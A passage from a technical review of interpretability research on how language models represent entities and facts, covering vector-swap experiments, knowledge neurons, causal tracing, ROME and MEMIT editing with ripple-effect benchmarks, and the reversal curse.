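The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four members, giving twelve ordered pairs, and four questions, for 192 trials in all. The swap put the expected answer first in 76 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, in some with months, rarely with animals and never with number words. When it failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, but the expected one had often moved up the ranking.

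The swap worked best when the original concept's vector was strongly present, but for numbers it was only weakly present. The model may do arithmetic with other representations, or it may represent a number in a direction that the lens does not find. The lens has one vector per token, so it can also miss entities with names longer than one token. For these, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors over passages in which a given word was about to appear. With these averaged vectors, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names, did not produce this change.

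The swap could have changed several separate copies of the country, as long as they all used the same direction, because the researchers changed every position and many layers. Anthropic therefore goes too far in arguing that if the model stored a separate copy for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one of the answers. The result does show that the computations for capital, language, continent and currency all accept the country in a common format. This is still fan-out, and it would be surprising if each question had a private representation of France.

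The successful country swaps support a shared identity with many later lookups at least as strongly as they support a ready-made bundle of attributes. The swap exchanges only the amounts of France and China in the vector, so if earlier layers had already written "Paris" in a separate direction, it would still be there afterwards. Since the answer usually became Beijing, the later layers must have used the country's identity to retrieve the capital, unless the vector for China itself includes "Beijing". A bundle is still possible if the model adds most of the attributes after the first layer where the swap is applied, because those later layers would then add facts about China.

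### Why the average success rate is not enough

An average does not show whether the answers change together. Suppose a swap works half the time for each of four questions. If the four readers are independent, the chance that all of them follow the same swap is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

If there is a single shared state that either changes completely or not at all, they all follow half the time. The average is 50% in both cases, but the distributions are very different:

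| Answers that follow the swap | Four independent readers | One all-or-none state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 1 of 4 | 4/16 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 6/16 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 4/16 | 0 |
| 4 of 4 | 1/16 | 1/2 |

None of the studies in this section reports this joint figure. Gurnee and colleagues give only totals for each question and category, but they publish the outcome of every swap, so readers could calculate it from their data. Yona's team used at most two questions per entity, which is too few to conclude much from.

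For countries, the totals imply that between six and ten of the twelve pairs changed completely. Each pair had four questions, and six of the 48 trials failed, so the failures fell in at least two pairs and at most six. With independent readers that each had the same 87.5% success rate, all four answers would change in about 59% of pairs, or seven of the twelve. The totals therefore fit either independence or a strong tendency to change together. They rule out a strict all-or-none state, because failures would then come in groups of four, and six is not a multiple of four.

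This calculation has to stay within one category, because pooling all 192 trials could produce apparent evidence for a shared state even if the readers are independent. The overall success rate is about 40%, and independent readers with that rate would produce only about one complete set of four among the 48 pairs. Countries alone contributed at least six, but this could simply be because countries are easy to swap and numbers are not. Preferably, the calculation should also account for some questions being harder to change than others.

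A shared state can also fail the all-or-none test. The mechanism that reads the capital from that state may switch to China's answer at a lower swap strength than the one that reads the currency, so a weak swap might change only the capital. It would then be wrong to conclude that the two facts are stored independently. Running the same pairs at several strengths would help, because answers read from a shared state should switch in a consistent order.

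Another of the team's experiments gives some reason to expect sharp changes. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the internal vector reflected the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was close to the vector for one country or the other, and it switched abruptly between them at some proportion. The mixture therefore seems to resolve to one country before most of the layers that would use it. But the researchers measured only the internal vectors and did not ask the model for that country's capital or language.

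### Entities that the text only implies

The word "France" was in the prompt in all the country trials, but the same method also works for entities that the model has to infer. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the vector for "spider" becomes active in the middle layers although the word never appears. When Gurnee's team replaced it with the vector for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions like this one, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

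A further experiment tested whether the model represents an unspoken entity the same way when different clues imply it. For each entity, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors over prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it. They then split the average into the part that a few lens vectors could reproduce, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, about as often as swapping the lens vectors. Swapping the larger part changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the lens vectors from changing in response. An entity the model infers from clues can therefore act through the same directions as one the text names, which would not be expected if the model used a lookup table keyed only on the name.

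The vectors for "spider" and "8" might overlap, in which case swapping the entity would also swap part of the answer. To test whether this explained the effect, the researchers compared swapping the entity with swapping the answer, starting from different depths. If the entity swap worked only because of the overlap, both swaps should take effect in the same layers. But the entity swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model appears to use "spider" before it has worked out "8".

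*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three invited responses to the research, also published by Anthropic. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains how the objection applies to countries. The output vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. The model could then name the capital of the country that makes champagne without a second lookup, by adding a general "Frenchness" to a general "capital city". Replacing the vector for "France" would automatically replace much of the vector for "Paris".

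Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude because of the difference in timing. But when Nanda and two colleagues repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate entity. Nanda suspects their questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are related in this simple way. This matters for the fan-out test because the country swaps use such pairs. Gurnee's team ran the timing control on two-hop questions, so it gives only indirect support for the one-step country results. Running it on each of the four country questions would be a better check. Continents and currencies would be useful cases because their vectors should be less closely tied to the country's name than the capital's is.

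### What still works without these vectors

A swap shows that a vector can determine an answer, but not that the model normally depends on that vector. To test for that dependence, Gurnee's team removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. They left in the vector for any word that was among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would disturb the model's intermediate steps and not simply delete the answer.

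With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero, but scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on finding an answer in a given text stayed near their original level. The researchers conclude that the model uses these vectors when it has to combine information flexibly, and doesn't need them for more automatic tasks, including recall of a single fact. Anthropic also lists "recalling simple facts" among the tasks that don't involve them.

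Two of the team's own results fit poorly with this. The score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Also, completing "The capital of France is" requires only a single fact, yet swapping these same vectors changes the answer accordingly.

The TriviaQA result may depend on the form of the question. A multiple-choice test shows the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it, whereas TriviaQA requires the model to produce it. Trivia questions also often describe an entity without naming it, which makes them similar to two-hop questions. If this explains the result, naming the entity in the question should make the model less sensitive to the removal.

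The swap result makes sense if the model has two routes to recalling the capital. One might use the lens vector for France, and the other might use the rest of the representation, such as attributes that early layers have already added. Removing the vector would leave the second route intact, while swapping it would add a strong signal for China that could override the second route. One-step recall would then follow the vector when it is swapped but still work when it is removed. A direct test would remove only v(France) and check which facts about France the model can still recall.

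Another experiment shows two such routes for the same information. Gurnee's team gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and its answers about the word for "hello" and the old national currency changed too. Across eight passages, nearly every answer to such questions followed the swap, so the parts of the model that read this vector must have changed together in most cases, whether or not they depend on each other. But when the model continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Part of the model therefore kept using a representation of Spanish that the swap had not changed.

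The same vector can also matter for one task and not for another at the same depth. One prompt implied France through croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Over 63 prompts of this type, removing the implied concept's vector from earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept. But when the model was asked to name something else of the same kind, removing the vector made it give the forbidden answer about five times as often. A shared entity state that many computations read fairly describes the results for questions about the language or the country, but not every computation that needs the information reads it from that state.

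### How widely the model uses the vectors

Gurnee's team also looked for fan-out in the weights. They measured how strongly the next MLP layer responds to different directions. In the middle layers, the response to lens vectors was up to about ten times as strong as the response to random directions, while the response to the output directions of individual neurons was about the same as to random ones. They also identified the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that copy lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. When they inserted a concept into the model's vectors and asked the model to report it, switching off these heads reduced the success rate from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads had no such effect.

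The researchers compare this to the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that many specialised brain systems can use a piece of information once it enters a shared workspace. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, agree in their response that using one representation in many computations fits the theory's idea of global availability.

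Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, are more cautious about the wide broadcast. The Jacobian lens selects directions that have a large effect on what the model will write, so these directions should also have unusually large effects inside the model, even if different vectors act through different mechanisms. They find strong evidence for a set of widely usable representations, but only suggestive evidence for a unified system that handles all of them in the same way. They also point out that the results for attention heads are averages, so a head might copy only some of the vectors.

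The weaker claim is enough for facts about France. An entity state requires many components to read France's own vector, and it doesn't matter whether the same machinery carries the vectors for "spider" or "eight" to the components that read them. But because of the selection effect, the weight measurements add little to the evidence from the swaps. A strong response to v(France) could come from components that only help the model output "France". The change from Paris, French and Europe to Beijing, Chinese and Asia is more specific evidence because it shows what the components do with the country.

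Nanda offers a reason why training would produce such a vector. The text after "Michael Jordan" could mention basketball or Chicago, so it helps the model to look up many facts about Jordan at once. Any concept that many components write and many others use is easier to handle if it has one consistent direction.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

Replacing a whole entity cannot show whether its attributes are separable. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark, tests this by measuring how well a method can find the part of an entity's representation that controls one attribute, so that changing that part affects the attribute without changing the others.

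The benchmark compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B. The best was a version of Distributed Alignment Search, which learns a set of directions such that swapping the values along them between two inputs has a chosen effect. This version was trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. Some attributes could be separated more fully than others, and the separation emerged over the layers. The result comes from one older model, but it suggested that an entity's vector can be only partly divided by attribute, not split into independent blocks like those in Ravfogel's construction.

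Attributes may be incompletely separated because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart, so changing one disturbs others by accident. Or they may depend on each other in a useful way. If someone changes the country a city is in, its continent and official language should often change as well. A benchmark that rewards keeping all other attributes fixed would count these changes as failures, even though a coherent state should produce them. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to check whether the other attributes change to values that fit the edit.

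Later experiments have not settled this for large models. Ravfogel's team made selective edits to random facts, which have no consequences for other facts, and Hernandez's team measured only the answer they meant to change. Yona and colleagues tried one case in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a vector to add at the layer of Obama's entity cell, so that the model would name a different spouse but still answer correctly about Obama's birthplace, party, office, daughters, vice president and book. Because the training rewarded both the new spouse and the preserved answers, the result shows that training can find such a vector, but not that the model stores the spouse separately. None of the six preserved facts had to change with the spouse, so the case also doesn't show whether the model's other answers about Obama's spouse would have changed to fit the new one.

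## Locating and editing single facts

If a language model recalls facts from a lookup table, researchers should be able to find the entry for (France, capital, Paris) in its weights and overwrite "Paris" with "Lyon". They have tried this by editing single neurons and whole weight matrices.

### What single neurons respond to

The 2020 study that compared MLP layers to key-value memories also examined what the keys and values contain. Geva and colleagues used a model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, and picked ten neurons at random from each of its 16 layers. For each neuron, they ran the beginnings of all training sentences through the model and collected the 25 that matched its key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

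They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings. In the first nine layers, most patterns concerned wording. One key in layer 1, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, there were more patterns of meaning, such as text about television shows or text ending in a time range. The keys therefore detect recognisable patterns, but the published examples are much broader than one entity, let alone one entity paired with one relation. Only one person judged each neuron, and the study did not check how many patterns people would find for random directions.

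Geva's team compared each neuron's value with the output vector of every word in the vocabulary to see which words the neuron promotes. They then checked whether the top-scoring word was the next word in the training sentence that best matched the neuron's key. In the first ten layers, the two words almost never matched. From layer 11 upwards, agreement rose to 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it means few neurons pair a pattern with its most likely next word. Neurons in lower layers may also output information in a form that this comparison doesn't detect.

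A layer's output usually doesn't come from a single neuron. In every layer, the word that the layer as a whole promoted most differed from every individual neuron's top word for at least 68% of 4,000 test inputs. When a neuron's top word did match its layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. The clearest single-neuron entries in this model therefore seem to hold common phrases rather than facts about countries.

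Many researchers now study "features" instead of neurons. They train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features, each of which ideally has one meaning. In 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared such features with the MLP layers' own keys and values. Both were similarly easy to interpret, with the autoencoders doing slightly better on some measures and the original neurons on others. But the two methods found different features, so we can't conclude that a model stores something in a unit just because the unit is easy to interpret.

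Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, found a larger difference when they tested fact recall in two Gemma 2 models. Removing one highly active feature from the vector after an MLP layer lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of switching off one neuron. Neurons that the researchers had linked to certain relations also responded to facts about other relations. The comparison gives features an advantage, because the vector after an MLP layer contains everything that earlier layers wrote, whereas a neuron adds only one term to it. For the same reason, a strong feature there could be part of an entity state as easily as part of a table entry.

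### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues linked individual facts to neurons in BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. To find the neurons behind a fact, they used integrated gradients, a method that gradually raises a neuron's activation from zero and adds up the effect on the answer. They then suppressed or amplified those neurons to check whether this changed how strongly the model expressed the fact.

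In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the same ranking to neurons in the last of the 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whereas neurons that stored facts should have differed between prompts about, for example, Paris and Jupiter. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer for 17 of the prompts, and by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh attributes this to the neurons tending to promote common words such as "the" and "in", which compete with the answer. Balogh also copied the neurons' activations from one country's prompt into another's, for five pairs of countries, and this never made the model answer with the first country's capital.

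A neuron can therefore strongly influence an answer without storing it. But this result does not extend far beyond the layer Balogh studied, since none of the other 11 layers had a comparable group of neurons. The model has often computed its answer before the last layer, and earlier studies found that MLPs add facts mainly in the early and middle layers. Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking can pick out the wrong neurons, but not that neurons never store facts. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B passed a stricter test, since suppressing one had little effect on recall about other entities, but each cell gave access to many facts.

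### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for facts in whole layers instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject and then finds out which internal vectors can repair it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model completes with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923:

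1. Add random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
2. Run the noisy sentence again, but at one token and in a few neighbouring layers, put back the MLP outputs from the undamaged run.
3. Measure how much of the probability returns.

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, outputs restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

On average, restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect in early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. From this result, Meng's team proposed that lookup happens in these layers. The result is good evidence about where the information is, but not about its form. As with swaps, the restored outputs could contain the answer itself or only the building's identity.

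### The rank-one edit

Meng's team then wrote new facts into these layers with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats an MLP layer's second weight matrix, W, as an associative memory. The columns of W are the neurons' values. The key k is the list of all the neurons' activations at the subject's last token, not the key of any single neuron. Without the bias, the layer's output at that token is Wk.

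To change France's capital to Lyon, ROME first needs a new output v*. It searches for a vector that, if the layer writes it at "France", makes the model complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". It then has to change W into a matrix W′ for which W′k = v*. Many matrices meet this condition, so ROME chooses the one that changes the outputs for other keys least, on average over a large sample of text:

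W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is the average of xxᵀ over the keys x in the sample, so it shows which directions other keys use. The edit has "rank one" because the added matrix is the outer product of two vectors. A later method, MEMIT, can edit many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) explains that MEMIT replaces the exact condition with a least-squares fit.

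The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key x, the layer's output changes by

(v* − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is the share of the edit that reaches x. Take the two-dimensional keys from the earlier example, with France = (1, 0), Japan = (0, 1) and Italy = (0.8, 0.6). Without C, Italy would receive 0.8 of the change intended for France, and Japan would receive none. With C computed from a sample that mentions the three countries equally often, Italy's share falls to 0.59, but Japan's becomes −0.35. The total squared disturbance is smaller, but ROME cannot eliminate it because the keys overlap.

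The same fraction is close to 1 for any other question about France, because ROME's key represents the name and not the relation. The edit therefore changes what the layer writes whenever the text mentions France, and the rest of the model has to limit the effect to questions about the capital. A successful edit is at least as consistent with the model storing a bundle of attributes for France as with it storing each fact in a separate entry.

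### Editing works away from the traced layer

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits should work best in that layer. Hase's team tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, applying ROME at nine different layers. They measured success by how far the probability p of the new, false answer rose towards 1:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

For example, if p rises from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

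Part of the explanation may be that ROME nearly always works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there is little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also predicted little when they used other editing methods, or tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most when the edit trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which closely resembles tracing itself. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success.

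The team hypothesizes that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A strong enough vector for "Lyon" in the residual stream can outweigh "Paris", regardless of where "Paris" comes from. A successful edit at one layer is therefore not evidence that the original fact was stored there.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, studied how edited versions of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B produce the new answer. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP layers, but most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and late layers. One would expect this if attention heads read the altered vector at the entity's name. However, the pattern was similar when the researchers left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, so it may be how these models produce any answer.

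### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues created a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether related facts change with the edited one and unrelated facts stay the same. It has six categories. For an edit that moves France's capital to Lyon, they would include questions like these:

| Category | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which country has Lyon as its capital? | France |
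| Compositionality I | Which river flows through the capital of France? | The Rhône |
| Compositionality II | What is the capital of the country whose anthem is the Marseillaise? | Lyon |
| Subject aliasing | What is the capital of the French Republic? | Lyon |
| Relation specificity | Which language do the French speak? | French |
| Preservation | If the edit adds a new neighbour to France, does France still border Spain? | Yes |

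Both kinds of compositionality chain two facts. Compositionality I starts from the edited entity and then uses a fact about its new capital. Compositionality II starts from a different subject, here the anthem, which leads to the edited entity.

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) compares the editing methods MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SUIT on 100 separate edits to well-known entities. AlphaEdit restricts weight changes to directions that the keys of other knowledge do not use. SUIT builds on AlphaEdit and also removes from the key whatever many entities share.

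| Category | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Compositionality I | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 22% | 60% | 50% |
| Preservation | 7% | 100% | 100% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT thus handled every alias but failed every chain that reached the entity through another subject. The correct answer to such a chain is the new object, "Lyon" in the example. A model that had learned to answer "Lyon" to any question about the French capital would pass, so the edit seems to have no effect on these questions.

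*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 100% on aliases for MEMIT in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, where Park's team found 13%. It also reports 0% on Compositionality II. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% may come from a small number of questions. The benchmark's original procedure drops a question if the edit failed or if the model lacks another fact needed to answer it, so different models and methods are tested on different questions. This may be why the alias scores differ.

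Cao's team avoided the shortage by choosing 120 edits, 73 of which had Compositionality II questions. ROME changed the edited fact itself in at least 96% of cases. On Compositionality II, ROME and MEMIT both scored 0% in GPT-2 XL and no more than 4% in Llama 2 7B, so the failure isn't due to having only a few questions.

But storage may not fully explain the failure. Putting the new fact in the prompt also scored 0% in both models, even though they only had to use a sentence already in the prompt. That method also failed on nearly all aliases, so it may apply a new fact only when the exact name appears.

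Some of the questions are also too hard for the models. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found that many depend on obscure facts that a model may never have learned. A small model that fails such a question after an edit might therefore have failed it anyway. They tested Llama 3.2 1B on questions about an edit's consequences whose answers did not appear in the edit itself. The unedited model answered 9.2% correctly. Accuracy rose to 12.7% with MEMIT, the best existing editing method in the comparison, and to 22.4% when the new fact was stated just before the question.

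### Methods that spread a change further

Some newer methods are also designed to account for the consequences of an edit. PropMEND trains a second network to adjust the weight update so that the edited model can answer questions about what follows from the new fact. It scored 22.4% on the same questions, as high a score as stating the fact in the prompt gave.

Liu and colleagues then built a fairer test from invented people and well-known places. For example, the model might learn that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States and then have to name the currency of the country where he was born. After PropMEND's edits, the model answered 64.0% of such questions correctly when the second network had trained on the same entities and relations, but only 17.7% in the hardest setting, where both were unfamiliar. If the second network had learned to change one state that every later component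 uses, its success should have depended less on having seen the particular relation. It may have learned to write particular consequences into the weights, although it could also have found a more general change that it fails to reproduce for new cases.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) edit a fact's consequences directly. For each edit, they generate related facts that should change and related facts that should not, and plan all the changes together. On 839 RippleEdits edits in Llama 3 8B, their method scored 58.2% on questions that chain facts, compared with 37.3% for ROME. Every method in the comparison also received the related facts to edit, which partly explains why the scores are higher than those for single edits. The scores therefore do not show that one change spreads by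 itself.

*MetaKE* (2026) reports improvements over AlphaEdit on both kinds of compositionality in Llama 3 8B, using single edits. Other methods leave the weights alone and alter the model's internal vectors while it answers. *SAKE* (2025) does this in the final layer. Cao's team developed a version called MEGA that acts on a range of middle and late layers. In their comparison, these two methods scored between 24% and 45% on Compositionality II, where ROME and MEMIT had almost completely failed. But both use a separate detector to decide whether the edit applies to a question, so the detector may link the Marseillaise to France without the model having to.

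### Damage to other facts

Edits also change facts that should stay the same. After ROME edits in Llama 2 7B, the model gave the right answer to 53% of the relation-specificity questions in Cao's test, compared with 86% when the new fact was only in the prompt. The questions were the same, so the weight change must have caused most of the difference. Huang's team tested five editing methods in GPT-J and found that, after an edit, the model no longer gave the right answer for an average of 65% of the related facts that should have stayed the same. Facts with keys close to the edited key changed more often, as expected from the formula for ROME's side effects.

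Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this damage in a model whose facts they had designed. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three rings, each containing every entity in a different random order. Each relation was a move of one to four places in either direction around one of the rings, which made 24 relations. A two-layer transformer learned these facts by predicting random walks between entities. It recalled 94–99% of them and combined two relations in ways it had not seen in training with 79–94% accuracy. Its internal vectors formed rings that matched the order of the entities, an instance of geometric memory.

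The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour, between one and four places away from the true one. They recorded the distances between all pairs of entity vectors in a matrix, D before the edit and D′ after it, and measured the distortion as

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is 0 if no distance changes and 1 if the changes are as large overall as the original distances. For false neighbours one place away, R averaged 1.8, and recall of facts in the other rings fell by about 2 percentage points. At two places, R was over 20 and recall fell by about 67 points. At four places, R reached about 28. Nishi's team calls this "representation shattering". Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes reduced recall by about 22 points on average. Among those edits, the amount of distortion explained about 90% of the variation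 in lost accuracy.

The model clearly did not store its facts in separate compartments of its weights. But the edit would also damage a lookup memory with overlapping keys, so the damage does not establish that the facts depended on a shared geometry, which the edit broke by moving one entity without the others. The side effects of ROME are proportional to v* − Wk, the difference between the new output and the old one. If the outputs lie on a ring, this difference grows with the number of places between the true neighbour and the false one, and so does the disturbance to the output for every overlapping key.

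A two-layer model also has little capacity to absorb an edit, and with R near 28, the change has overwhelmed the original arrangement. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months. As the statements moved further from the truth, the ring formed by the month vectors became more distorted and the model's score on a reasoning benchmark gradually fell.

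### Separate storage or an edit in the wrong place

Low scores on Compositionality I fit separate storage, but the near-zero scores on Compositionality II do not fit a simple lookup table. After an edit that changes France's capital from Paris to Lyon, a model can be asked for the capital of the country whose anthem is the Marseillaise. A model with only one entry for France's capital would identify the country as France, retrieve the edited entry and answer "Lyon". If the model could answer this question before the edit and still answers "Paris" afterwards, it must have a second copy of the fact or a route to the first that bypasses the edit.

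A question that implies France without naming it is likely to bypass a ROME edit. ROME changes an early or middle layer, and the change takes effect when the key for the name "France" appears there. The question about the Marseillaise never contains the name. If the model infers the country only in a later layer, the edited layer has already run by the time France becomes active. The swaps in Claude models suggest that an inferred entity acts through the same directions as a named one. A shared state for France in the middle layers could therefore still lead to "Paris", while the edit affects only questions that contain the name.

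The choice of v* could cause failures on Compositionality I in a similar way, if v* only promotes the word "Lyon" and doesn't represent the city in the form other components need to find its river. The edit would then have changed one reader's output and left the rest of the entity state intact.

This defence of the entity state could be used to explain away almost any failed edit, so it needs its own test. Researchers could take chained questions that the unedited model answers correctly, look for a representation in the middle layers that is active whether the text names France or only implies it, and change the capital to Lyon there. If the shared-state explanation is right, the answer to the question about the Marseillaise should become "Lyon" without a detector to identify the question as being about France. If the edit still works only for questions that name France, separate storage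 becomes the more likely explanation.

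## Reversed questions, chained questions and facts changed in the text

The two accounts also predict how a model will answer certain questions, which researchers can test without changing its weights. If a model has one coherent state for France, it should be able to name the country when given Paris and the capital when given France. It should reach the same state when a question only implies France, and a text that gives France a new capital should change that state. A lookup table needs a separate entry for each direction of a fact, and it cannot contain a fact that the text has just introduced.

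### The reversal curse

A model that learns a fact in one direction often cannot produce it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* by training GPT-3 further on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. The largest GPT-3 model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. In the latter case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. Training on other facts in both orders did not help. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt.

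The same thing happened with real people. Berglund's team asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When given the parents' names instead, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

Newer models do much better on real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. Direct questions asked for the entity that comes second in the passage, and reverse questions for the one that comes first. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. All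 but one model did worse on reverse questions. The gap is much smaller than in 2023, but the tests differ. A Wikipedia fact may well appear elsewhere in the other order, whereas GPT-3 was trained on each invented fact in only one order.

In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one, but that doesn't follow, because a model can answer these questions with the association stored in only one direction. If "Tom Cruise" is among the options, it can retrieve his mother's name from the entry for Cruise and compare it with the name in the question.

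Seo and Lim (2026) tested such a check in *Distilling Directional Verification*. They gave lists of 64 candidate names to small open models that had trouble naming a child when given the parent. For each candidate, they measured how probable the parent's name was after "[child]'s parent is". The highest-scoring candidate was a true child for 87.9% of 512 parents. Scoring the candidates in the direction of the question, from parent to child, found a true child for 74.6%, even after a correction for common names.

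The children in this test were the ones with Wikipedia articles. When the parent was the notable person, models were better at naming the child from the parent than the parent from the child. This suggests that models attach a fact mainly to the entity that the training texts are about. A model would then have a detailed entry for Tom Cruise that includes his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but hardly any entry for her.

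### One entity with two representations

The reversal curse is expected on the lookup account, but it is also consistent with some versions of the entity-state account. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" can add Mary to Tom's bundle of attributes without adding Tom to Mary's. The curse does contradict the strong claim that each entity has one coherent state, because under that claim a fact about a couple should be available from either person.

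In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose that the reversal curse arises from the two ways a model represents a person. When "Mary Stone" is the subject of a sentence, early layers build a vector from the tokens of her name, and when she is the answer, late layers produce a vector that leads the model to write her name. Wang and Sun conjecture that training does not make these vectors match, so what the model learns about Mary as an answer is unavailable when she is the subject.

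Suppose, for example, that "wife" adds the vector (0, 1) to the subject and that "husband", as the model has learned from other couples, adds (0, −1). If Tom is at (1, 0), training on the sentence about his wife moves Mary to (1, 1). Adding "husband" to Mary then gives (1, 0), which is Tom, although the model never trained on that question. If Mary instead has separate vectors for reading and predicting, the same training moves only the predicted vector to (1, 1). The vector for reading stays at, say, (−2, 3), and adding "husband" gives (−2, 2), which is far from Tom.

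Wang and Sun tested the idea by training transformers on invented facts with six pairs of inverse relations. The training data gave all the facts about one group of entities in both directions, so the models could learn the rule. For a second group, it gave each fact in only one direction, and the models had to supply the other.

In the first experiment, entities had no names, and each was a single trainable vector. Standard transformers learned to reverse facts without any special training. The mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the number of layers and entities. These are each model's best scores on the test facts at any point in training, so they slightly overstate performance. In the second experiment, each entity had a two-token name, like a first name and surname, and shared each token with nine other entities. Accuracy on reversed facts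 was 0.0%, whatever the depth of the model.

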